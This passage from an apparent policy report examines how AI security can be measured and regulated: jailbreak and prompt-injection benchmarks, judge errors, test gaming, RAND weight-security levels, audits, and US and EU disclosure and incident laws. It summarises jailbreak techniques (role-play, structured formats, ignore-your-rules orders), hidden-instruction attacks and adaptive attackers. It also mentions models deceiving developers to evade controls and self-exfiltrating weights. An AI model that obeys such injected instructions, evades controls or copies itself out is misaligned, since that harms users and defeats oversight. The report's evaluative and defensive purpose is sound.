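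The team rewrote the requests using 12 jailbreak techniques taken from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. It dropped one technique from the results because the automated judge could not assess it properly. Each model received both the plain and the rewritten requests. The main measure, the "resilience gap", is the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share of safe answers to the rewritten ones.

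The eight models all have weights that anyone can download. The team ranked candidates by recent downloads and took at most one per company in each of two size classes:

- **Smaller models:** Gemma 3N E4B (Google), LFM2-24B-A2B (Liquid AI) and Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba).
- **Larger models:** DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B (Google), GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI), Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) and MiniMax M2.7.

The team left out models available only through their owners' services, because those owners might forbid such testing and the team could not control what happened to its secret prompts. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about the leading closed models.

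A group of language models scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on how far it helps someone carry it out. In most categories a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it is still unsafe. Each model then gets a grade. The top grade, "Excellent", requires at most 0.1% unsafe answers. The other grades depend on how the model's rate of unsafe answers compares with a reference model's. Up to half the reference rate earns "Very Good", and three times the reference rate or more earns "Poor".

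Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The team could not tell whether these three models recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave answers that the judge misread.

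The attacks most weakened the models' strongest refusals. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. Techniques based on role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and those that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding the request, changing its wording or ordering the model to ignore its rules did so less than 15% of the time.

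The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. In a check against human labels for 859 answers, most of them labelled by one person, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. These error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report at least that share of answers as unsafe, even for a flawless model, yet the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The checked answers must have differed from the rest, perhaps by being harder to judge, so nobody can use the error rates to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise, though they consider the judge stable enough for relative grades.

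MLCommons keeps the exact techniques, the rewritten prompts and the judge's configuration secret. Publishing them would help people misuse models, especially downloadable ones, which nobody can patch centrally. It would also let developers train against the test or tune their models to score well with the judge. MLCommons also withholds each model's results by category because, with only 24 requests per category and an unreliable judge, it cannot attach a proper margin of error. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. The original 264 requests are not secret, because they came from a public collection, but MLCommons plans to draw on a private one in future.

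### How a test fails once it has legal weight

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses an economic model to argue that the more a benchmark score affects regulation or sales, the more a company gains by influencing the test. In the model, a score reflects a system's true quality plus bias and noise, and it becomes less informative as the benchmark ages. A test item distinguishes between systems only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best ones can do, and it loses value as developers learn what it contains. The paper offers theory on this point, not evidence that companies have cheated, and it mainly concerns tests of ability. But research on security tests has found several weaknesses that a company could exploit.

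Training on the test items is the simplest way to inflate a benchmark score. A developer that has the attacks can teach its model to refuse them, which raises the score even if a slightly different attack still works. Developers can also do this by accident when they collect training data from web pages that contain the test.

Another problem is saturation, when nearly every system gets top marks and the test no longer separates them. A saturated security test may only mean that the attacks are old or too narrow, whereas a saturated ability test at least means that systems have mastered the items. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed how misleading near-zero attack success rates can be. It tested seven models on documents containing hidden instructions. The standard attacks pursued goals unrelated to the user's task, such as inserting an advertisement. Other attacks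 aimed to produce an answer that looked right but contained an error or something harmful. The table gives the share of language tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Standard attacks | Attacks aiming at an error | Attacks aiming at harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
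| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5 on the standard attacks but does much worse on the other two sets. Meta's model, which was specially trained against prompt injection, goes from 3.2% to 36.7%. Ordinary use may be safer, because some of the errors the attacks caused were minor, such as scheduling a payment a day late, and the researchers switched the models' reasoning off or kept it low where they could. But they also used the same attacks on every model without adapting them, and adaptive attackers can do far more damage. Shaw cites earlier work in which such attackers overcame eight defences, with success rates above 50%. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that fixed tests create a false sense of security.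 Zou works for Gray Swan, which runs adaptive competitions and may benefit from this argument, but the evidence supports it.

A company that is allowed to choose its own test can choose a setting that favours its model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic published both results. A company that published only the programming result would have misled its customers, even though the result was accurate.

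Errors in judging can change a score even more than the choice of attacks. Shaw audited a prompt injection test that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if it used the tool for the user's legitimate task. Shaw then built a corrected test, recorded new runs with it and scored those runs both ways. The success rate was 21.7% under the original method and 1.2% when Shaw checked what the agent had done with the tool. In the original test, 39 of the 43 attacks had never reached the agent. Careful judging methods can also produce different results. In *INFUSE*, a language model classified 19.6% of runs as compromised, and a rule-based check classified 15.4% that way.

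Many of the answers models give in safety tests are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five widely used safety and bias benchmarks on 26 small language models. Several of these benchmarks score a safe answer as 1, an ambiguous one as 0.5 and a harmful one as 0, then average the scores. A model that is safe half the time and harmful half the time therefore gets the same 0.5 as a model that produces only gibberish. On HarmBench, one of the five, the judge rated 55% of answers from a group of 16 models as ambiguous. Changing how those answers were counted moved models by an average of more than seven places in the ranking of 16.

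The tests in that study mostly concern harmful answers in general, and the problem is smaller for larger models, whose answers are easier to classify. But if a regulator did not specify how to count unclear answers, much of the result would depend on whoever ran the test.

### Making tests harder to game

Keeping test items secret is the obvious way to protect against developers training on them. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live items hidden but publishing everything about how the test works: who governs it, who writes the items, how they check for leaks and when they retire old material. MLCommons comes close to this. Gray Swan also keeps most of its attacks private and intends to refresh them every quarter, but it gives developers the attacks that succeeded against their own models. This helps developers fix real weaknesses, and it also lets them train on part of the test before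 the next edition.

Keeping test items secret and replacing them regularly creates problems for a legal regime. A developer that fails a secret test will want to see the evidence, and a court may well agree that it should. New items also make scores from different years hard to compare. MLCommons reported an average gap of 19.8 points for text models in an earlier version and 7.57 in the latest, but the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed, so the fall does not show that models became safer. Running the same reference model through every edition would help to distinguish score changes caused by a harder test from those caused by a weaker product.

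Outside testing addresses a different weakness, which is that developers can otherwise choose the test and the setting, and report only the best of several runs. Outside testers need to be independent as well as skilled. AI developers helped sponsor the Gray Swan competition and design its tasks. Their expertise was useful to the organisers, but the same involvement would create a conflict of interest in a test that decided whether they could sell a model. Deciding who should run and pay for legally required tests is part of designing audits.

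Reporting under a fixed attack budget makes results easier to compare. The budget should specify how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker knows, how much time and computing power are available, and whether the attacker may adapt the attacks. Results at one, ten and 100 attempts would be far more useful to a buyer than a single percentage. But no budget can represent every future attacker, and a generous one is expensive because it takes skilled people's time.

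The last option is to require developers to disclose their method and results without setting a pass mark. Current disclosures show why the method matters. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, while Anthropic reported a 31.5% attack success rate for a browser agent. VentureBeat explained that OpenAI's figure came from known attacks in one setting, and Anthropic's from an attacker that adapted across 129 browser environments. A reader who converted 0.963 to a 3.7% failure rate and compared it with 31.5% would learn almost nothing about which product was safer. A useful disclosure would include the attack budget, the settings tested, the safeguards in use, the judge's error rate and the results of every run, including the bad ones.

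For now, this kind of disclosure is a better basis for law than a single pass mark, because scores depend too heavily on the attacker and the judge. However, a company could still publish a terrible result and keep selling its product. A legislature could deal with the worst cases by setting a minimum standard for resisting old, well-known attacks, which any competent developer should be able to stop. Failure would be good evidence of carelessness, but a company should not be entitled to call its product secure just because it passed.

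## Measures of how well a developer protects its models

Testers could send Northmoor's email agent 1,000 malicious messages and count how many worked, but they can't measure Northmoor's own defences that way. A serious attempt to steal model weights may occupy a team for months, and a developer may face only a handful in its lifetime. Suppose nobody has stolen Northmoor's weights in its first five years. If thefts happen at random and at a steady rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on that rate of 3/5, or 0.6 thefts a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one theft in any given year is 45%, so five years without a theft is compatible with very weak security.

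A developer with a clean record may still have had a model stolen without noticing, because copying a file leaves the original in place. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies with poor monitoring will also find fewer incidents, so a regulator who ranked developers by reported incidents would favour them.

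Averaging a company's strengths does not make sense either, because an attacker needs only one complete route to the weights. Spending more on defenses against hackers does not make up for a gap in physical security or staff vetting. If Northmoor encrypts and guards its master copy but forgets another copy on an old test server, the thief will steal that one.

Most measures of company security count controls, because controls are much easier to measure than protection itself. For example, an auditor can establish in a morning whether staff need a hardware key to log in. These measures then infer protection from the controls, and that inference can be wrong.

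### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale comes from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access, and the scale has a security level for each class. With help from 32 interviewed experts, they rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each route to the weights would be for each class when attacking an average technology company. A defence against a route generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers were rated above 1 for that route. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below.

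| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second login factor, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
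| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Several people's approval for sensitive access, software that hinders copying, elite testers hired to break in |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, about a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers of defence |
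| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for weights not in commercial use, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, which appears at SL4, uses special hardware to shield data from the rest of the machine while a program is working on it.

Northmoor is below SL3 because any of its 40 engineers, acting alone, can copy the weights. It could still reach SL2, which covers only attackers from outside the company.

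Each RAND security level is defined by an outcome, such as stopping criminal syndicates, and has a benchmark, which is a list of controls that the researchers judged to be the minimum for that outcome. A law that simply required "SL3" would leave unclear whether a developer had to achieve the outcome or install the controls. A developer could install every listed control and still lose its weights to criminals, or it could keep criminals out by other means. RAND warned that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

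The lists are also less certain for the higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Above that, some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. The definitions reflect this uncertainty. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for a system at SL5 it is enough that it "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The study concluded that SL5 was not achievable in 2024.

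### What has changed since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has started to turn the top level into something a company could build. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), still assumes an attacker with a billion-dollar budget but widens what the developer must protect. Besides the weights, the draft covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, data that an attacker could poison, and outputs from which someone could reconstruct the model. The developer must also prevent tampering and disruption, whereas the 2024 scale dealt only with theft.

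The draft puts all this work on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that use the weights directly, and each enclave must fit in one building. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop a thief even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether long-distance links can withstand attack by a state. They also report that current commercial AI chips lack some of the protections SL5 needs. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of the work.

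A separate scale now measures how well developers protect their training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain these methods and defined five cumulative "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker. RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so a legislature would have to decide which level to require.

### Where the leading developers stand

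METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 leading developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All but that of the South Korean firm Naver included commitments to protect model weights. Some policies set targets on the RAND scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, recommended SL2 for models that could help make weapons and SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

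Companies rarely say which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers' levels were not publicly stated anywhere and could offer only a personal estimate.

The best recent evidence is a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026, cited here through other outlets' coverage. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with security reviews placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at that level. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same "at or just below" grade, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*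 (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3.

Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a serious limitation, because many SL3 controls cannot be seen from outside. But Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 supports a similar conclusion. According to Faisal, the report placed sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of the company's current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against them. The grade of roughly SL3 is therefore plausible, but no one outside the companies can check it control by control.

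### What European and American documents measure

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines a goal with a list of controls. A developer must write a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and it must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. An earlier draft set SL3 or its equivalent as the minimum. The final text has no numbered level, so companies that sign the Code can set goals that cover different attackers.

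An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal. The developer keeps a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and at least every six months reviews who may use them. It also checks the backgrounds of people with access and has testers try to break in. The developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. These security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The register would be especially useful to Northmoor because it would reveal a forgotten copy.

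ETSI's European standard EN 304 223 grew out of a British government code and sets a security baseline for AI systems of every kind, from a bank's chatbot to a frontier model. Its 13 principles are arranged by stage of a system's life, from design to disposal, and include training staff about threats to AI, keeping track of models and data, checking suppliers, testing before release and deleting models securely. Each principle contains provisions, some compulsory for anyone who claims to follow the standard and others advisory. The standard lists good practices but does not grade developers or specify which attackers they must be able to stop, so a developer could meet it in full and still be far from SL4.

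NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, in development since August 2025, are also lists of controls. An overlay selects the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue that matter for a particular use and adapts them. NIST planned separate overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Because overlays build on the catalogue, companies that already use it can see what AI adds to their existing duties. The SL5 draft is an overlay for the same reason, but unlike NIST's series, it starts from a specified attacker.

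None of the three documents grades maturity, meaning how thoroughly and consistently an organisation carries out a practice. The RAND scale does so in places, where its benchmarks refer to CISA's model for "zero trust", the principle that a network should verify every request even if it comes from inside. A developer needs CISA's "Traditional" stage for SL1, "Initial" for SL2, "Advanced" for SL3 and "Optimal" for SL4. Maturity grades give more information than a yes or no, but a company can be mature at practices that would not stop its most likely attacker.

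### Checklists, penetration tests and operating figures

Suppose Northmoor has improved its security so that nobody can copy weights from the main data centre without a colleague's approval. A new law requires the company to prove that it is secure, so it gathers three kinds of evidence.

An auditor first checks Northmoor against 60 controls and finds 57 in place, a score of 95%. The weights are encrypted, the approval rule works, and staff log in with hardware keys. The auditor examines the systems Northmoor has listed, so the result depends on that list being complete.

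Northmoor then hires six people for a four-week penetration test, in which they try to break in as an attacker would. On the ninth day they enter through a contractor's account and find a full copy of the weights on an old server that the approval rule never covered. Northmoor fails the test even though it passed the checklist, and the three missing controls did not contribute to the failure.

Northmoor deletes the copy, closes the account and hires the team again. This time the testers fail, and the company passes. But its operating figures, which measure the defences' day-to-day performance, are poor. Its policy is to fix critical software flaws within 14 days. Of the 50 it learned about last quarter, it fixed 40, in an average of five days, and left the other ten open for more than two months. The testers happened not to need any of those ten. If Northmoor published only its average repair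 time, it would report five days, because open flaws have no repair time to include. Publishing the share fixed within 14 days, which is at most 80%, would reveal the backlog.

A checklist is cheap, covers many controls and makes companies easy to compare, but it doesn't show much about whether the controls work together. Operating figures reveal neglect between inspections, though a company can choose flattering ones or close difficult cases without solving them. A successful penetration test is the hardest evidence to explain away, because it proves that a route exists. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude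 used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Such a break-in reveals a weakness that must be weighed against any checklist score, but entering a company's systems does not necessarily mean reaching its models' weights.

A penetration test in which the testers fail to get in proves much less. Testers have a fixed fee and a few weeks, and they cannot threaten an engineer's family as a real attacker might. If a law required only "a penetration test", a developer could comply by buying a brief scan of its website. The SL3 benchmark requires an elite outside team, substantial funding, access to designs and code, and tests that begin with an insider's privileges.

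The most informative measure combines tests with operating figures. If Northmoor's testers secretly try to remove 20 dummy files and its monitors catch 17 attempts, its detection rate is 85%. Unlike a count of real incidents, this figure includes the attempts the company missed. The sample is small, so the true rate for attempts of that kind could be from about 62% to 97%, and a foreign intelligence service would probably be harder to catch. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes staged thefts of this kind, both automated and manual.

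### Whether anyone can verify or afford protection against states

Critics can fairly object that nobody can verify the protection SL4 and SL5 are meant to provide. The best state attackers use methods that defenders have not yet discovered, so no private tester can fully imitate them. The experts who helped design the levels also could not agree on what they require. A certifier therefore could not know whether a company is safe from foreign intelligence services.

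But an inspector can verify many of the individual defences. Suppose Northmoor's weights fill two terabytes and a hardware device limits data leaving its network to 100 kilobytes a second. A thief using that connection would need about 231 days to take an uncompressed copy. Some experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. An inspector could confirm the limit by measuring it directly, but that would not show that Northmoor had stopped every other route, such as someone carrying a disk out of the building.

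Inspectors can also disprove a security claim more easily than they can prove it. If one engineer can copy the weights without anyone else's help, Northmoor has not reached SL3, and therefore has not reached SL4. A claim that survives testing is more credible if the testers are more skilled. Mitch and colleagues propose that the government run its own penetration tests, alongside inspections and protected whistleblower reports. Government testers may know techniques that private firms do not.

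Anyone reading an audit result also needs to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four grades for the audit itself. At the lower grades the auditor relies more on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the lowest grade as a starting point for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. It also recommends that findings expire when the conditions behind them change. Under this approach, "SL3 controls present, checked with limited access in March" would be a more accurate statement than "SL3 certified".

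The objection about cost is stronger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private firms can provide. Each extra layer costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to others. Competition makes the problem worse. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of its safety policy that made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry. The company also dropped its promise to pause if it could not implement the required protections, though it did not lower any existing protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

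This reasoning supports a common requirement better than no requirement. If every major developer had to meet SL4, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by paying for it, although foreign competitors might still escape the cost. For SL5, the usual reply is that governments should share the cost. *AI Security Priorities* suggests co-funding, guaranteed purchases or shared facilities, and IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a national sprint to reach SL5. Only the few models whose theft would threaten national security would need that level. Thiergart and colleagues would also start now on buildings and chips that take years to prepare, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

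Anthropic has begun to test how much such isolation would reduce productivity. In October, it reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) that it had built prototype environments for working under extreme security and had begun using some of the controls. It considered the project's goals broadly achieved. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the plan had also included simulating the corresponding physical security, which the company admitted had not been a focus. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

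The higher levels of security may arrive too late for the models that need them most. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and its policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for that stage. The SL5 Task Force regards the same stage as the main reason to have SL5, but is aiming for 2028 or 2029. No developer could comply with a law that required SL5 today. A requirement to meet SL3 soon and begin the slow construction work for the higher levels would be demanding but feasible, and inspectors could check much of it.

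## What AI laws require companies to publish and report about security

No AI law in force requires a developer to reach a numbered security level such as RAND's SL3. The American state laws require developers to publish how they guard their weights and to report certain incidents to officials. EU law also requires adequate protection, and developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice describe their protections to a regulator, mostly in private.

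California passed the first of these laws, S.B. 53, in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with wording close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with S.B. 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled in significant part on the other two.

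All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of these developers must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect the same day but gives developers until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The table compares the state laws with the EU's Code and the proposed FRONTIER Act.

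| Law | Who must describe weight security | What they must describe | Who receives it | Deadline for reporting an incident | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | How they approach the security of unreleased weights | The public | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | In detail, how they handle it | The public | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
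| Illinois S.B. 315 | As in California | As in California | The public, and an auditor who sees the full text | 72 hours | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The attackers they mean to stop, every security measure, and how the measures meet that goal | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
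| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Information on how they secure nonpublic weights | The public; the Under Secretary gets the full text | 72 hours | Framework due one year after enactment |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all four American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours and direct the report to the police or another suitable authority.

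### How much a developer has to write

California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten items. The seventh item covers weights: "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The statute sets no minimum level of detail and lists no controls.

If Northmoor's revenue passed $500 million, it might publish this entry: "We restrict access to unreleased weights to authorised staff, encrypt stored copies and follow recognised industry practice." If Northmoor does encrypt the copies, the entry could be entirely true, because the 40 engineers who can each copy the weights are authorised staff. The attorney general might argue that the entry describes no real practice, but the statute contains no test of how much is enough.

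A fuller entry would state that 40 people have access and that none of them needs a colleague's approval. It would also name the attackers the defences are meant to stop and give the share of staged thefts that the company's monitors caught. Both entries address the same item in the statute, but only the fuller one would help a customer judge the risk.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same clause on weights but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject. Northmoor's one-sentence entry would probably not meet this requirement, although the act does not define "detail". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* returned to California's weaker wording. New York's wording may still have effects elsewhere, because a developer that publishes one framework for all three states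 would have to satisfy the most demanding version. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has looser wording than New York's law, but a federal official could add minimum contents by regulation. It also uses "nonpublic" weights where the state laws use "unreleased" weights, which removes a small ambiguity. Under the state laws, a company might argue that it has "released" a model it sells online, even though customers cannot download the weights.

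The EU's Code requires much more disclosure, but to a smaller audience. Its security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires each signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe the developer's security goal and "all security mitigations implemented", and explain how they meet the goal. It must also cover how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as the RAND study the Code cites. The developer must include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

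Northmoor could not easily leave its 40 engineers out of such a report, because the Code's measures include limiting how many people have direct access to the weights. The company would have to describe its limit or justify an alternative. It also could not set a goal of defending against only a very weak attacker. The Code has no numbered levels, but every security goal must cover non-state outsiders, which the glossary defines as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That is close to the attacker in RAND's SL3.

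The American texts focus on protecting model weights. None has a clause on protecting training methods or on stopping outsiders from hijacking a working agent. Large developers must summarise assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report for each new model. The assessments might include jailbreak tests, but no clause requires developers to report an attack success rate.

The EU's Code requires developers to test how well their safeguards withstand jailbreaking, to the extent that their case for a model's safety depends on those safeguards. The Model Report gives the results of the relevant tests, explains the scoring and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. That is enough information to interpret a score properly, but in most cases only the AI Office will read the report.

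### What a developer may redact

The three state laws let developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

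If Northmoor's framework gave the number of engineers with access and named the software that controls that access, the company might redact both. It has a good case for redacting the software's name, because an intruder who knew it would know where to look for flaws. Redacting the number is harder to justify. A foreign intelligence service might find it useful to know how many people it could try to recruit, but the public could also learn from the number that Northmoor's controls are weak. The state laws let Northmoor make the initial decision about what to redact.

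In California, no official automatically receives the full text, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation if the developer had kept a copy. New York officials don't automatically receive it either, but the state's law lets the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. From 2028, an outside auditor in Illinois will be able to read the unredacted documents, but the act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

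The FRONTIER Act would require a developer that redacts a publication to send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would otherwise restrict redactions less than the state laws do, because it adds developers' "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds and does not require a redaction to be necessary. The Under Secretary could, however, set standards for justifying redactions. This is a reasonable compromise if the Under Secretary's staff have the time and expertise to examine what they receive.

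European officials receive the most information. A signatory gives the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it internally. It also submits its Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires otherwise. It publishes summaries only if they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its defences.

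Redaction rules only affect what a developer has written down. Northmoor's one-sentence entry contains nothing worth redacting, so the company would have no redactions to justify and no fuller version to show officials. A vague framework gives a developer more privacy than a detailed one with passages removed, and it takes less work. Access to unredacted copies will help U.S. officials only if the law also requires enough detail in the original.

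### When stolen weights count as an incident

The state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Loss of control of a model counts under a similar condition. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

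The FRONTIER Act's definition is almost identical, but it does not require death or injury for incidents involving the weights or loss of control. Unauthorised access to the weights is therefore enough by itself, and the developer must report it within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred.

The difference could be months. Suppose criminals copy Northmoor's weights on 1 March and the company discovers the theft on 10 March. In September the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under the FRONTIER Act, Northmoor would have to report the theft by 13 March. Officials could then look for the stolen copy and warn likely targets.

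Under the state laws, Northmoor would not have to report anything in March because nobody had been harmed yet. It would have to report in September only if it learned that the attackers had used its model. It would then have 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. But Northmoor cannot monitor a stolen copy, so it might never find out. The 24-hour rule would not apply in March either, because it covers only what already counts as a critical safety incident.

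The injury condition spares officials from reports of trivial lapses, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets no minimum level of seriousness. Under the Act, an employee could trigger a report by opening a folder of weights without permission, even if they closed it immediately. This extra burden seems acceptable because few companies train frontier models, and an official can read a report about a harmless mistake in minutes.

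As a compromise, an earlier New York State Senate print of the bill counted theft of weights or unauthorised access to them, even without injury, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This test would have excluded the employee who opened the wrong folder but probably included the theft from Northmoor. The final law does not contain the test.

The EU's Code also covers breaches that injure no one. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code gives "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example. Its glossary defines this as access to the weights or their transfer out of secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. However, the duty applies where the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach. That wording fits a model that copies itself out of the company's network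 better than a thief who copies the weights while the model is idle. The glossary suggests that the drafters meant to cover both, but a developer could dispute that the duty covers the theft.

European incident reports must also contain more than American ones. The American state laws require a developer to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and describe it briefly in plain language. A signatory of the EU's Code must describe the chain of events and its response in its first report, then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Its final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, must analyse the root cause.

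### The Cathedral intrusion

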